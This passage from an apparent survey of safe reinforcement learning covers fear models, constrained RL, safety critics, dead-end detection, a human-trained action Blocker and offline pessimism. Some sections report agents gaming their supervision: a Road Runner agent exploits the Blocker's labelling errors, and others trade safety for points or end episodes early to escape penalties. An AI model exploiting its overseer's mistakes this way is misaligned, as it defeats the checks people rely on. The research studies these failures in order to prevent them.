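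Lipton and colleagues found that replaying catastrophes to the DQN more often did not help, so they concluded that the agent needs the idea of a danger zone around the catastrophe. Replay can still help against forgetting in other settings. In 2019 Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting between tasks with CLEAR, a method that replays old experience and also trains the agent to keep acting in those situations as it did before. The behaviour their agent rehearsed was worth keeping, unlike the behaviour a DQN rehearses when it replays its accidents.

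The comparison with the plain DQN does not isolate the effect of the learned penalty. An agent with intrinsic fear also receives the full fear factor as a penalty on the fatal step, whereas the plain DQN only stops receiving rewards when it falls. Some of the benefit in Adventure Seeker could therefore come from the 40 points lost at the moment of falling. A fairer control would have been a DQN with the same penalty for falling but no fear model. The agent in the Pong experiment was close to such a control, and it relapsed despite its huge penalty, but it used another algorithm in another game.

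### Three Atari games

Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of only 0.5 in Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway. Agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than plain DQNs in all three games.

Seaquest is the most revealing of the three because intrinsic fear raised the score without making the agent safer. The player steers a submarine, shoots fish for points, and dies by colliding with them or running out of oxygen. Over three runs, agents with intrinsic fear earned much more reward than plain DQNs but died about as often. They seemed to die less at first, then switch to a style of play that earned more points but led to more deaths.

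The fear factor of 0.5 is small, which helps explain such a trade. Suppose the fear model gives its maximum output on each of the five steps before a death. The penalties on those steps add up to 2.5, and the fatal step adds another 0.5, for a total of 3. If each fish counts for 1, as it does in the usual DQN set-up, three extra fish offset the whole penalty. The agent also loses the points it could have earned after death, but so does a plain DQN. In Adventure Seeker the penalty could be 40 times as large as any reward. With a fear factor of 0.5, the penalty is small enough that an agent will still take risks if they earn enough extra points.

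Intrinsic fear improved results more in Asteroids and Freeway than in Seaquest. In Asteroids, the player shoots drifting rocks and loses a life by hitting one. In Freeway, the plain DQN never got the chicken across the road, whereas a DQN with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. Lipton and colleagues credit reward shaping, but that explanation is incomplete, because an agent that only feared cars should keep the chicken on the pavement, where nothing can hit it. The penalties may have helped by giving the network something to learn from in a game where almost every reward is zero, but the experiment does not separate that effect from the avoidance of cars.

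### The first catastrophes

The fear model learns only from catastrophes that have already happened. Even the good early runs in Cart-Pole included a few hundred of them. That is acceptable in a simulation, but not if each failure destroys a robot or injures somebody. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) makes this criticism of methods that must sample dangerous states before they can avoid them. Lipton and colleagues aimed only for an agent that does not keep repeating its mistakes.

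Catastrophes must also be recognisable. A fall or a lost life is easy for a program to detect. If a trading agent slowly ruins its owner's reputation, there may be no single moment to label, and a failure that nobody notices never reaches the danger buffer. Worse, states that led to it can enter the safe buffer if the episode later ends in another catastrophe.

The method also assumes that an agent can tell from its state when a catastrophe is near. Lipton and colleagues point out that a self-driving car can't hit a pedestrian in the next second if nobody is nearby, so distance from people is a useful sign of safety. They expect the method to fail where a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state. For example, an agent with a button that deletes all its files is always one action from catastrophe. Its fear model evaluates states rather than actions, and no state would be safer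 than another.

### The same forgetting elsewhere

Agents can forget useful skills in the same way they forget accidents, if their current behaviour never takes them to the states where those skills matter. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) examined agents that had learned useful skills before training on a new task. If a skill is needed only late in the task, the agent doesn't reach that stage early in training and may have lost the skill by the time it does. Standard techniques for retaining knowledge reduced the problem in Montezuma's Revenge and in the dungeon game NetHack, where they helped raise the best score by a neural network from about 5,000 points to more than 10,000.

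A network that learns which states are forbidden can suffer from the same fault. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) uses the term "constraint forgetting" for cases where areas the network had marked as forbidden became permitted again in later rounds of training. The remedy resembles the danger buffer. In each round, the algorithm saves the states that the network rates as most clearly forbidden and keeps training on them. Unlike the danger buffer, which holds the states leading up to real accidents, this memory relies on the network's own ratings, so it can preserve mistaken prohibitions as well as correct ones.

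When the environment changes during training, limiting safety violations can conflict with limiting forgetting. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compared algorithms designed for each goal. Those designed to limit violations committed fewer of them but forgot more than those designed to limit forgetting. A combined method called Safe EWC, which adds a safety penalty to a technique that resists changes to important weights, had the fewest violations and the second-least forgetting, but it earned less reward. Another variant, which tried to protect the weights associated with safe behaviour, did not prevent violations. Preserving what a network learned about safety is evidently not enough if the current reward still favours unsafe actions.

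The two-buffer design is still in use. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with a network that predicts whether it will stay on its feet over a fixed number of steps. They kept safe and unsafe experience in separate buffers and drew a fixed share of every batch from each, because falls become rare as the robot improves and the network could otherwise forget them. They used the prediction to correct the robot's actions directly instead of lowering its reward.

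Ju and colleagues soften the sharp cutoff of the fear radius. In training, a state n steps before a fall gets a weight of wⁿ, where w is at most 1. If w is 0.9, the weight is 0.59 five steps before the fall and 0.07 25 steps before it, so the predictor learns mainly from states where the link to the fall is clear. They also train several predictors and rely on the more pessimistic ones, which makes the robot more cautious in situations that its training data cover poorly.

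The length of the warning mattered as much for the robot as for the pole. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best when the researchers pushed the robot harder than in training. With 50 steps, the predictor was harder to train and tended to overestimate danger, which lowered the robot's reward and sometimes made it fall more often. The right horizon depends on how quickly a machine can recover, so a designer has to find it again for each one. The predictor also still needs examples of falls. Ju and colleagues gather them in simulation, where falls do no damage, but a simulator can produce only the kinds of failure it models.

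## Other ways to learn avoidance: human signals, demonstrations, constraints and blocked actions

An agent with intrinsic fear learns to recognize danger from its own accidents, so it must have some accidents first. People can often recognize danger without having an accident. A driver grows tense before a sharp bend, and a child can learn from a parent to keep off the road. Some researchers have built penalties from this kind of outside knowledge. Others leave the reward unchanged and either limit the average harm the agent may do or block dangerous actions.

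### A driver's pulse as a warning

When a person is startled or afraid, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, which weakens the pulse in the fingertip. *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) turned this response into a reward. Four experienced drivers each steered a simulated car through a maze of walls and ramps for about 20 minutes, with a pulse sensor on one finger. McDuff and Kapoor then trained a neural network to predict the strength of the pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the driver's view. Its typical error on parts of the recordings not used for training was between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the driver.

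The pulse weakened when drivers came near an obstacle, whether or not they hit it. The network could therefore learn about danger from many more moments than the few that ended in a crash.

A DQN then learned to drive in the maze with the reward

total reward = w × extrinsic reward + (1 − w) × predicted pulse strength,

where w is between 0 and 1. The extrinsic reward was for speed in one task, for distance from the start in another and for reaching a goal in a third. A collision cost 10 points and ended the episode. Over ten runs, agents that received a suitable mixture of the two rewards learned faster in all three tasks than agents that received only one of them. Values of w around 0.25 worked best. With lower values, the car stayed safe by hardly moving.

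McDuff and Kapoor measured caution by episode length, because every crash ended an episode. Giving more weight to the pulse led to longer episodes earlier in training. Part of this effect may be unrelated to danger, because the predicted pulse strength is never negative, so the agent gets some reward for every step it survives, whatever the network has learned.

One comparison suggests that the pulse network did help. McDuff and Kapoor replaced its output with a simple function of the car's distance from the wall, which also ranged from 0 to 1 and rose as the car moved away. In the speed task, the agent with the pulse network earned more extrinsic reward and had longer episodes than the agent with the distance function. They suggest that the network captures context that distance alone does not, such as the risk of turning at high speed.

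They also tried reducing the weight on the predicted pulse over time, with w = 1 − 1/N in episode N. The reward in the first episode comes entirely from the predicted pulse, but its weight falls to a tenth by the tenth episode and a hundredth by the hundredth. Episodes in the speed task were longer than with a constant w of 0.25, apparently because the agent first learned to avoid crashing and then learned to drive fast.

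### Fear conditioning from examples

Rodney Sanchez and his co-authors based *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* on how young animals learn fear from their parents. Their test environment, Sidewalk, is a simulated pavement beside a road. The agent sees only what is in front of it and earns a reward for reaching a goal. Stepping into the road ends the episode with no penalty, so the reward gives no direct sign that the road is dangerous.

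The method has four steps:

1. The researchers record 38 short sequences in which the agent approaches the road within three actions, and 38 in which it takes three actions in other directions.
2. A network learns to turn each sequence of three images into a list of numbers and stores the results in a memory.
3. As the agent explores, the network encodes its three latest images in the same way and measures their cosine similarity to the stored examples. Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The network converts the similarities into a probability that the agent is repeating a dangerous approach.
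4. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a penalty that grows with it.

A sequence of three images can show whether the agent is moving towards the road, which a single image cannot. A penalty based on a single image would discourage the agent from looking at the road at all, even when it is walking safely beside it.

Sanchez and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 1,000 episodes of at most 150 steps. These are the averages over five runs:

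| Agent | Episode length | Total fear penalty | Extrinsic reward | Highest extrinsic reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No fear | 115.1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Fear of single images | 60.8 | −29.6 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | −6.2 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | −3.6 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | −9.5 | 0.001 | 0.082 |

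None of these agents learned the task. An earlier method that starts from a ready-made optimal policy averaged 0.769. Fear of sequences lengthened the episodes at the two lower thresholds. This suggests that the agents stayed out of the road for longer, but an agent can also last longer by wandering without looking for the goal. At the highest threshold, episodes were slightly shorter than with no fear.

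The penalty for fear of single images was meant to keep the agent out of the road, but it gave the agent a reason to walk into it. The penalty never switched off and averaged almost half a point per step. At that rate, the agent would lose about 73 points by lasting all 150 steps, while the goal was worth at most 1, so it did best by ending the episode as soon as possible.

### Why a rare accident needs an enormous penalty

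Even a penalty that applies only to real accidents is hard to set. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) considers a car learning to overtake. An episode without an accident has a return between −1 and 1. An accident has probability p and a return of −r, so it lowers the average return by about pr. If pr is much smaller than 1, the agent can gain more by overtaking often than it loses by crashing occasionally. The penalty r must therefore be much larger than 1/p, where p is the highest accident rate the designer will accept.

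A penalty this large makes the returns extremely variable. Their variance is approximately

p r² − (p r)² ≈ p r²,

which equals 1/p when r = 1/p. Suppose the acceptable rate is one accident in a billion episodes and the penalty is a billion, the least that could matter. The standard deviation of the return is then about 32,000, although nearly every return lies between −1 and 1. Estimating the average return to within about 0.1 would take 100 billion episodes. The agent would also have to wait a billion episodes, on average, for its first accident at that rate, and until then the penalty would have no effect on what it learned.

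Penalising near misses reduces the problem. If one near miss in a thousand ends in an accident, the designer can penalise every near miss by r/1,000 instead of every accident by r. The average penalty stays the same, but its variance falls by a factor of about 1,000. Any penalty for danger states, including intrinsic fear, has this advantage, provided that the near misses it penalises are the ones that lead to accidents.

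Designers have often set penalties far too low. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined published reward functions for self-driving cars and calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked earned more reward than driving. Under the strictest function, driving still earned more for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

Low penalties are useful early in training. An agent at first drives so badly that with a realistic penalty it would correctly learn not to move, and would never gain the experience it needs to improve. The paper suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent's driving gets better, much as intrinsic fear phases in its fear factor.

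Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that safety should not depend on the reward. In their design, a learned policy chooses a target speed, a position in the lane and which cars to give way to. A separate planner, which does not learn, then looks for a path that fits those choices without leaving the road or coming too close to another car's predicted path. They demonstrated the design on a difficult merging manoeuvre in simulation, but did not compare it with other methods. The planner's safety depends on how well it predicts what other drivers will do.

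### A limit on cost, with a price that adjusts itself

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the harm separate from the reward. At each step, the agent receives a reward and a cost, for example a cost of 1 for touching an obstacle. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, give the most widely used formulation:

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d.

The designer chooses the budget d, which is often easier than choosing a penalty. People can discuss a requirement such as "at most one collision in a thousand trips", but the right penalty for a collision depends on how the rest of the reward is scaled.

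The usual way to solve this problem is to subtract λ × cost from the reward and let the algorithm adjust λ, called the Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of experience,

λ ← max(0, λ + η (average cost − d)),

where η is a learning rate. With a budget of 25 and η = 0.01, an average cost of 45 raises λ by 0.2, and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price for violating the constraint. It has the same role as the fear factor, but it keeps adjusting throughout training.

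The penalty weight λ can be unstable. If it adjusts too slowly, the agent keeps breaking the limit, and if it adjusts too strongly, the agent becomes overcautious. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) found that results depend heavily on η, so the designer has replaced one hard-to-choose number with another. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds that a large λ can disrupt policy learning by forcing abrupt updates.

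Some of this instability comes from the mathematics. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a policy whose average cost c does not change. The best λ for that policy minimises λ(d − c). Because this expression is linear in λ, its minimum is at λ = 0 when c is slightly below the budget d, and at the largest allowed λ when c is slightly above it. The best λ therefore jumps from one extreme to the other as c crosses the budget, even if the cost is measured perfectly. Adding a term proportional to λ² removes the jump, so that λ rises in proportion to the excess cost.

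A limit on the average also allows rare disasters. If 99 episodes have no cost and one has a cost of 2,500, the average is 25 and the agent is within its budget. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) rejects this formulation for systems in which a single failure is unacceptable. A tiny budget does not solve the problem, because the agent still has to experience an accident before it can tell that its cost is too high.

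### Safety critics and recovery policies

A safety critic is a network that estimates the risk of each action before the agent takes it. In *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), the critic learns from the target

risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk × average of risk(s′, a′),

where c is 1 if the current state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. The result is the probability of a future violation, with later violations counting for less.

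The discount factor γ_risk and a risk threshold determine how early the critic warns of a violation. If γ_risk is 0.9, a violation that is certain to happen in 11 steps gives a risk of 0.31, and one 12 steps ahead gives 0.28, so a threshold of 0.3 triggers the alarm 11 steps before the violation. Together, the two settings work much like the fear radius, except that the warning comes later if the violation is less certain.

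The agent has two policies. The task policy, which is trained only to maximize reward, proposes an action. If the risk of that action is below the threshold, the agent takes it. Otherwise, a recovery policy trained to reduce risk chooses a different action. The task policy is still trained as if its proposed action had caused what happens next, so it learns that proposing the risky action leads to a detour. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

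Thananjeyan and colleagues trained both the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations before the agent started its task. To record violations in a maze, they placed the agent in various positions and steered it into the nearest wall. For a task in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up a block without toppling others, they used 20,000 recorded steps, although 1,000 were enough for good results. The agent performed much worse without this earlier training.

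Recovery RL was tested against five other methods that used penalties or constraints, in six simulated tasks. Its ratio of successes to violations over the whole of training was between 2 and 20 times as high as that of the next best method. On a real surgical robot, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles, the improvement was about threefold, but each algorithm had only three runs. Most of the competing methods used the same pretrained critic, so the advantage over them came from handing over control rather than from better information about danger. The methods that relied on a penalty were also sensitive to its size.

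In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened. The critic had detected the danger, but the agent could not escape it. An earlier warning might have helped in some cases, and a better recovery policy in others.

### Dead ends

*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) defines a dead end as a state from which the agent will reach an undesired final state whatever it does, possibly many steps later. In a danger state, by contrast, the agent can often still escape.

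The distinction exposes a weakness of the fear radius. Suppose an agent enters a dead end 40 steps before it dies. With a fear radius of 5, the fear model learns to recognise only the last five steps, when it is too late. To survive, the agent had to avoid entering the dead end. The late warnings in the bad Cart-Pole runs were a similar problem.

Fatemi and colleagues train a separate value function Q_D to find dead ends, with a reward of −1 for reaching an undesired final state and 0 for everything else. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) uses no discounting, so the distance to the final state doesn't matter. The maximum in the Q-learning target keeps penalties from spreading to states with a safe exit, so a value of −1 marks exactly the dead ends, where every available action leads to disaster. In general,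 −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest probability of a bad outcome that the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s.

The agent then limits how often it takes each action:

probability of choosing a in s ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

If an action leads to disaster at least 80% of the time, the agent may choose it no more than 20% of the time. The limit works with any exploration method and leaves the task reward unchanged. It is most useful when many dead ends lie between the agent and a distant reward, as on a narrow bridge where a random step usually leads to a fall. The 2019 paper tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, among other tasks.

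Researchers can't let an agent experiment on patients, so Fatemi, Killian and colleagues learned the values from the hospital records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these patients, 1,881 died. The networks trained on 25 possible combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Because deaths were rare in the data, every training batch of 64 examples included two from a separate store of final steps before death, similar to a small danger buffer.

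On patients held back for testing, the method flagged as harmful more than 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It also identified 2.7% of the patients who died as having entered a dead end up to 48 hours before death. Records cannot show what would have happened under a different treatment, and Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method at another hospital. They recommend it only as a warning for doctors.

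The idea can also make a recovery policy less overcautious. Recovery RL may rate a state as dangerous just because the agent's current policy handles it badly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) instead considers whether any policy could escape from the state. The paper proves that this lets the agent explore a larger area without loss of safety, as long as it starts in a safe state and uses a suitable threshold.

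### Blocking actions: the human-trained Blocker

In the Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues, a human oversees the agent only at first. For about four and a half hours, the person watches a slowed-down game, replaces each catastrophic action with a safe one and penalizes the agent for trying it. A neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate these decisions, then takes over permanently. The researchers set its threshold low enough to catch nearly every catastrophe, which also causes some false alarms.

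The experiments used three Atari games, Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner. In Space Invaders, a catastrophe was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, agents learned Pong and Space Invaders without causing any. Agents that were penalized but not blocked kept causing catastrophes in all three games and also scored worse.

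The Pong Blocker worked equally well on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen.

Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by losing a life at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by playing the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented this until about 16 million frames into training. The agent then learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position unlike anything in the Blocker's training data, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no supervision. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, a retrained Blocker reduced the rate to 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without supervision.

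An agent that searches for reward can thus end up exploiting its supervisor's errors. A fear model has the same vulnerability, since the agent receives no penalty for entering dangerous states that the model wrongly rates as safe.

The human labour may be the greatest obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. The 166 is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and it was low only because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. If the agent had already learned some caution and attempted one in every 100,000 observations, collecting the same training set would have taken about 110 days. For falls from ledges in Montezuma's Revenge, the estimate is at least a year.

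In these experiments, the overseer could prevent every catastrophe at the last moment. A human who blocks only the final action cannot help an agent that is already in a dead end.

### Fewer accidents during training, or only afterwards

A method can prevent accidents during training only if it includes some knowledge of danger before the agent starts to explore. The pulse network, the memory of dangerous approaches, a pretrained safety critic and the human overseer all provide this knowledge. A Lagrange multiplier usually starts without it and increases in response to constraint violations, so the agent has to cause harm before the method takes effect. A critic or dead-end value function that learns from scratch also needs accidents first. Even with good prior knowledge, penalties discourage an action without making it impossible.

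Benchmarks usually evaluate constrained methods by their final policy. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe reinforcement learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three difficulty levels. They trained every agent for 500 million steps and counted the final policy as safe if its average cost stayed below 25. One method subtracted the cost from the reward, while others used multipliers, growing penalties or limits on each policy update. No method was best across the tasks, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved.

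Training does not guarantee a safe result even on a single task. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on a simulated car that had to reach a target. After one or two million training steps, 13.2% of test episodes ended in catastrophe. With an added danger signal from a model trained on images and text, the rate was 12.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Outside knowledge helps only if it gives the agent information about danger early enough to act on.

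Correcting the agent's actions has given better results in some tests. *CAPSULE* (2026) uses a learned model of a robot's movements to adjust unsafe actions before the robot takes them. In a simulated task with a one-legged hopping robot, it had the fewest violations of the methods compared. An agent with a Lagrange multiplier had the most, and it earned more reward because it ignored the limit.

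Oh and colleagues used a safety filter that replaces an action only if it could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. In several tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, they recorded no safety violations during training, and the finished agents performed as well as unfiltered ones or better. They proved that such a filter need not reduce performance in the long run. The agent experiences the filtered world as another environment, so an algorithm that normally converges will converge there too. Because the filter allows every safe action, the best policy in the filtered environment gets as much reward as the best safe policy in the original one.

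The proof requires a perfect filter and a safe starting point for every episode. Safety is no longer guaranteed if the filter misses a dangerous action, and blocking too many actions can reduce the agent's reward. The agent also still needs the filter after training, because it may never have learned which of its actions the filter was replacing.

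## Penalties for the unfamiliar: the novelty bonus subtracted

Fear models, safety critics and safety filters all need information about what is dangerous. An agent can also avoid states and actions simply because it knows little about them. These two kinds of aversion are easy to confuse, but they can lead to opposite choices. A fear model should steer a mountain guide away from a crevasse, however well the guide knows it. A penalty for unfamiliarity would instead steer the guide away from the untouched snowfield beside it, even if the snowfield is safe.

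A penalty for unfamiliarity requires no examples of catastrophe. It uses the same quantity as a curiosity bonus, such as a visit count or a prediction error, with a minus sign. Its main use is training agents that cannot explore at all.

### Why untried actions look too good

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, such as hospital records or human driving, without trying any actions itself. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) explain why ordinary Q-learning does badly in this setting, even with recordings of experts. The target for each recorded transition contains max Q(s′, a′), taken over all actions in the next state s′, including actions that were never recorded there. The network's value estimates for those actions are unreliable because there is no data to correct them.

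Some guesses are too high and some too low, but taking the maximum selects the high ones. Suppose the recorded action in s′ has a true value of 1, and ten unrecorded actions have true values of 0 but guessed values scattered between −2 and 2. The target will probably use a value well above 1 for an action whose true value is 0. That error then enters the targets for earlier states.

An agent with a count-based bonus corrects such overestimates by trying the action. An offline agent can't try it, so the error stays.

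### Where to subtract the bonus

The obvious remedy is to subtract a novelty bonus b from the reward:

y = r − b(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′).

This does almost nothing. The agent trains only on recorded pairs of state and action, and for those the bonus is close to zero. The overrated action is a′, which the penalty doesn't touch. Rezaeifar and colleagues therefore subtract the bonus from the value of the next action, a method they call anti-exploration:

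y = r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)].

Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.9 and the bonus for the recorded pair (s, a) is 0. In the next state, a recorded action has an estimated value of 1 and a bonus of 0, while an unrecorded one has an estimated value of 3 and a bonus of 2.5.

- **Bonus subtracted from the reward:** y = 0 − 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.
- **Bonus subtracted from the next action's value:** y = 0 + 0.9 × max(1 − 0, 3 − 2.5) = 0.9.

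The agent must also choose its actions by Q − b, or it would still take the action with the guessed value of 3.

If the values were exact for every state and action, the two versions would lead to the same policies. The penalty for the unrecorded action would then enter that action's value as soon as the algorithm updated it. Offline, the algorithm never makes that update, because no recorded transition starts with that action.

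Rezaeifar and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder to reconstruct the recorded actions given the state, and used its reconstruction error as the bonus. They tested the method on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data for simulated robots on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. On walking, running and hopping tasks, the method averaged 50.3, slightly below the 52.3 for conservative Q-learning, an established method that directly lowers the values of unrecorded actions. On tasks with a robot hand, it averaged 42.6, compared with 40.3 for conservative Q-learning.

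Scores depended heavily on the quality of the recordings. The one-legged hopping robot scored 11.7 when it learned from a random policy's data and 111.6 when the data mixed near-optimal and mediocre behaviour. An agent that stays close to its data can recombine recorded behaviour, but it can't do much if little of that behaviour is good.

### Random network distillation as a penalty

Random network distillation (RND) failed as a penalty in Rezaeifar and colleagues' experiments, though it had seemed a natural choice. RND measures novelty by how badly one network predicts the output of another with fixed random weights. Its errors were nearly the same for recorded actions as for random or shuffled ones, and they concluded that it could not distinguish familiar actions from unfamiliar ones.

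Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the test and got the opposite result. RND separated the two kinds of action about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks. In the earlier study's published code, they found that the predictor had two fewer layers than the network it had to imitate, which could explain the failure. They couldn't be sure, because the study had not listed its final settings.

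Even so, an agent with a plain RND penalty performed poorly. To find out why, Nikulin and colleagues removed the value estimates and trained a policy network only to minimize the penalty. The network should have learned to copy the recorded actions, but with most designs its actions stayed far from them. The penalty was high in the right places, but its slope did little to guide the network towards the recorded actions. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, the slope pointed towards the recorded action only close to that action.

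The cure was a change to the fixed random network. Instead of feeding it the state and action side by side, Nikulin and colleagues used the state to rescale and shift the features that the network computes from the action. The slope then pointed the right way across the whole range of actions in the toy problem. These are the average D4RL scores of the resulting method, SAC-RND, and two others:

| Method | Walking, running and hopping | Ant-like robot in a maze |
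|---|---:|---:|
| Same learning algorithm, no penalty | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 73.6 | 50.6 |
| SAC-RND | 85.2 | 76.6 |

One ensemble method that needs up to 50 value networks also averaged 85.2 on the first group, and the best ensemble averaged 83.6 in the mazes. These tests used a different collection of data from the 2021 tests, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

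Visit counts work as a penalty too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from

Q(s, a) − β / √n(s, a),

which is Strehl and Littman's bonus with the sign reversed. (The version they tested also multiplies the penalty by the logarithm of the number of training steps so far.) The difficulty is again how to count things that never repeat exactly. A grid with ten cells per dimension would need 10²⁰ cells for a robot described by 20 numbers. Chen and colleagues instead trained a network to turn each state and action into a sequence of four labels, and counted the sequences. Their method averaged 83.3 on 15 datasets, compared with 82.3 for SAC-RND and 78.5 for a method that counts on a grid. The lead over SAC-RND is smaller than the variation between runs. On two hopping datasets, their scores varied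 widely, which they attribute to excessive penalties for unfamiliar actions.

### Penalties on imagined experience

An offline agent can also learn a model of its world from the recordings and practise inside it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual form of the penalty:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where u is the model's uncertainty, often measured by the disagreement within an ensemble. Subtracting from the reward works in this case because the model also generates transitions for unrecorded actions, and their penalties are not zero.

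The penalty's effectiveness depends on how accurate the uncertainty estimate is. According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), inaccurate estimates often lower performance and make the policy generalise poorly. The size of ensemble disagreement also varies between tasks, so designers have to tune λ repeatedly.

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration*, replaced the ensemble with a single network that rates the familiarity of each action in its state from 0 to 1. The logarithm of this rating is the penalty on the next action's value. The algorithm also multiplies the ratings along each imagined sequence and stops the sequence when the product falls below a threshold, which is 0.95 for the walking tasks. If every step is rated 0.99, the product is 0.951 after five steps and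 0.941 after six, so the sequence ends at the sixth.

Removing the penalty while keeping the cutoff reduced the total score on 12 datasets by 12.5%. But on two of the three datasets recorded from random policies, the agent did slightly better without the penalty.

### What pessimism guarantees

Researchers call the general principle pessimism, the reverse of optimism in the face of uncertainty. In the earlier example, one slot machine paid 0.6 on average over 100 plays and another paid 0.5 over four. An optimist adds the bonus of 1/√n and plays the second machine, while a pessimist subtracts it, values the machines at 0.5 and 0.0, and plays the first.

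If the bonus is at least as large as the error in each average, the pessimist's possible loss has a simple limit:

true value of its choice ≥ pessimistic value of its choice ≥ pessimistic value of the best machine ≥ true value of the best machine − 2 × bonus of the best machine.

If the machine with 100 plays is the best, the loss is at most 0.2. If the other machine is the best, the loss is at most 1, which is true of any choice when payouts lie between 0 and 1. The same reasoning extends to sequences of decisions. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic agent can compete with any policy the data cover well, while comparable guarantees without pessimism require data that cover every policy the agent might consider.

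This guarantee is about reward, and the novelty penalty is low for any well-recorded behaviour. If the data contains many recordings of reckless driving, the penalty won't discourage it. Only the task reward or a separate penalty for danger can do that.

### When avoiding the unfamiliar leaves an agent stuck

A pessimistic agent avoids regions with little data even if they are better, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two slot machines. The data contain only plays of the first, which pays out half the time. When an ensemble of models is trained on these data, their predictions differ about ten times as much for the second machine as for the first. If the penalty for these differences is large enough, the agent plays the first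 machine forever. If the second pays out 90% of the time, the agent wins about 50 of every 100 plays instead of about 90.

Ni and colleagues' alternative agent has no penalty. It treats the ensemble as a set of possible worlds, plans for the best average result across them, and remembers what has happened since it started acting. It therefore tries the second machine a few times and keeps playing whichever is better. It earns slightly less than the pessimistic agent if the second machine is worse, and much more if it is better.

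The full algorithm matched leading pessimistic methods across 33 datasets and set new records on seven. It did best when the recorded behaviour was poor, or of medium quality with moderate coverage. It keeps some caution by stopping imagined sequences where the model becomes too uncertain. The argument for trying the second machine also assumes that a bad try wastes only one play. If one pull could destroy the agent, it would have no later plays in which to use what it learned.

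Pessimism also causes a problem when engineers want to improve an agent after its offline training. They need new data, but the agent keeps to what it already knows. Rewarding it for approaching the edge of the known region may not help, because it can settle at one attractive point. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, call this "parking".

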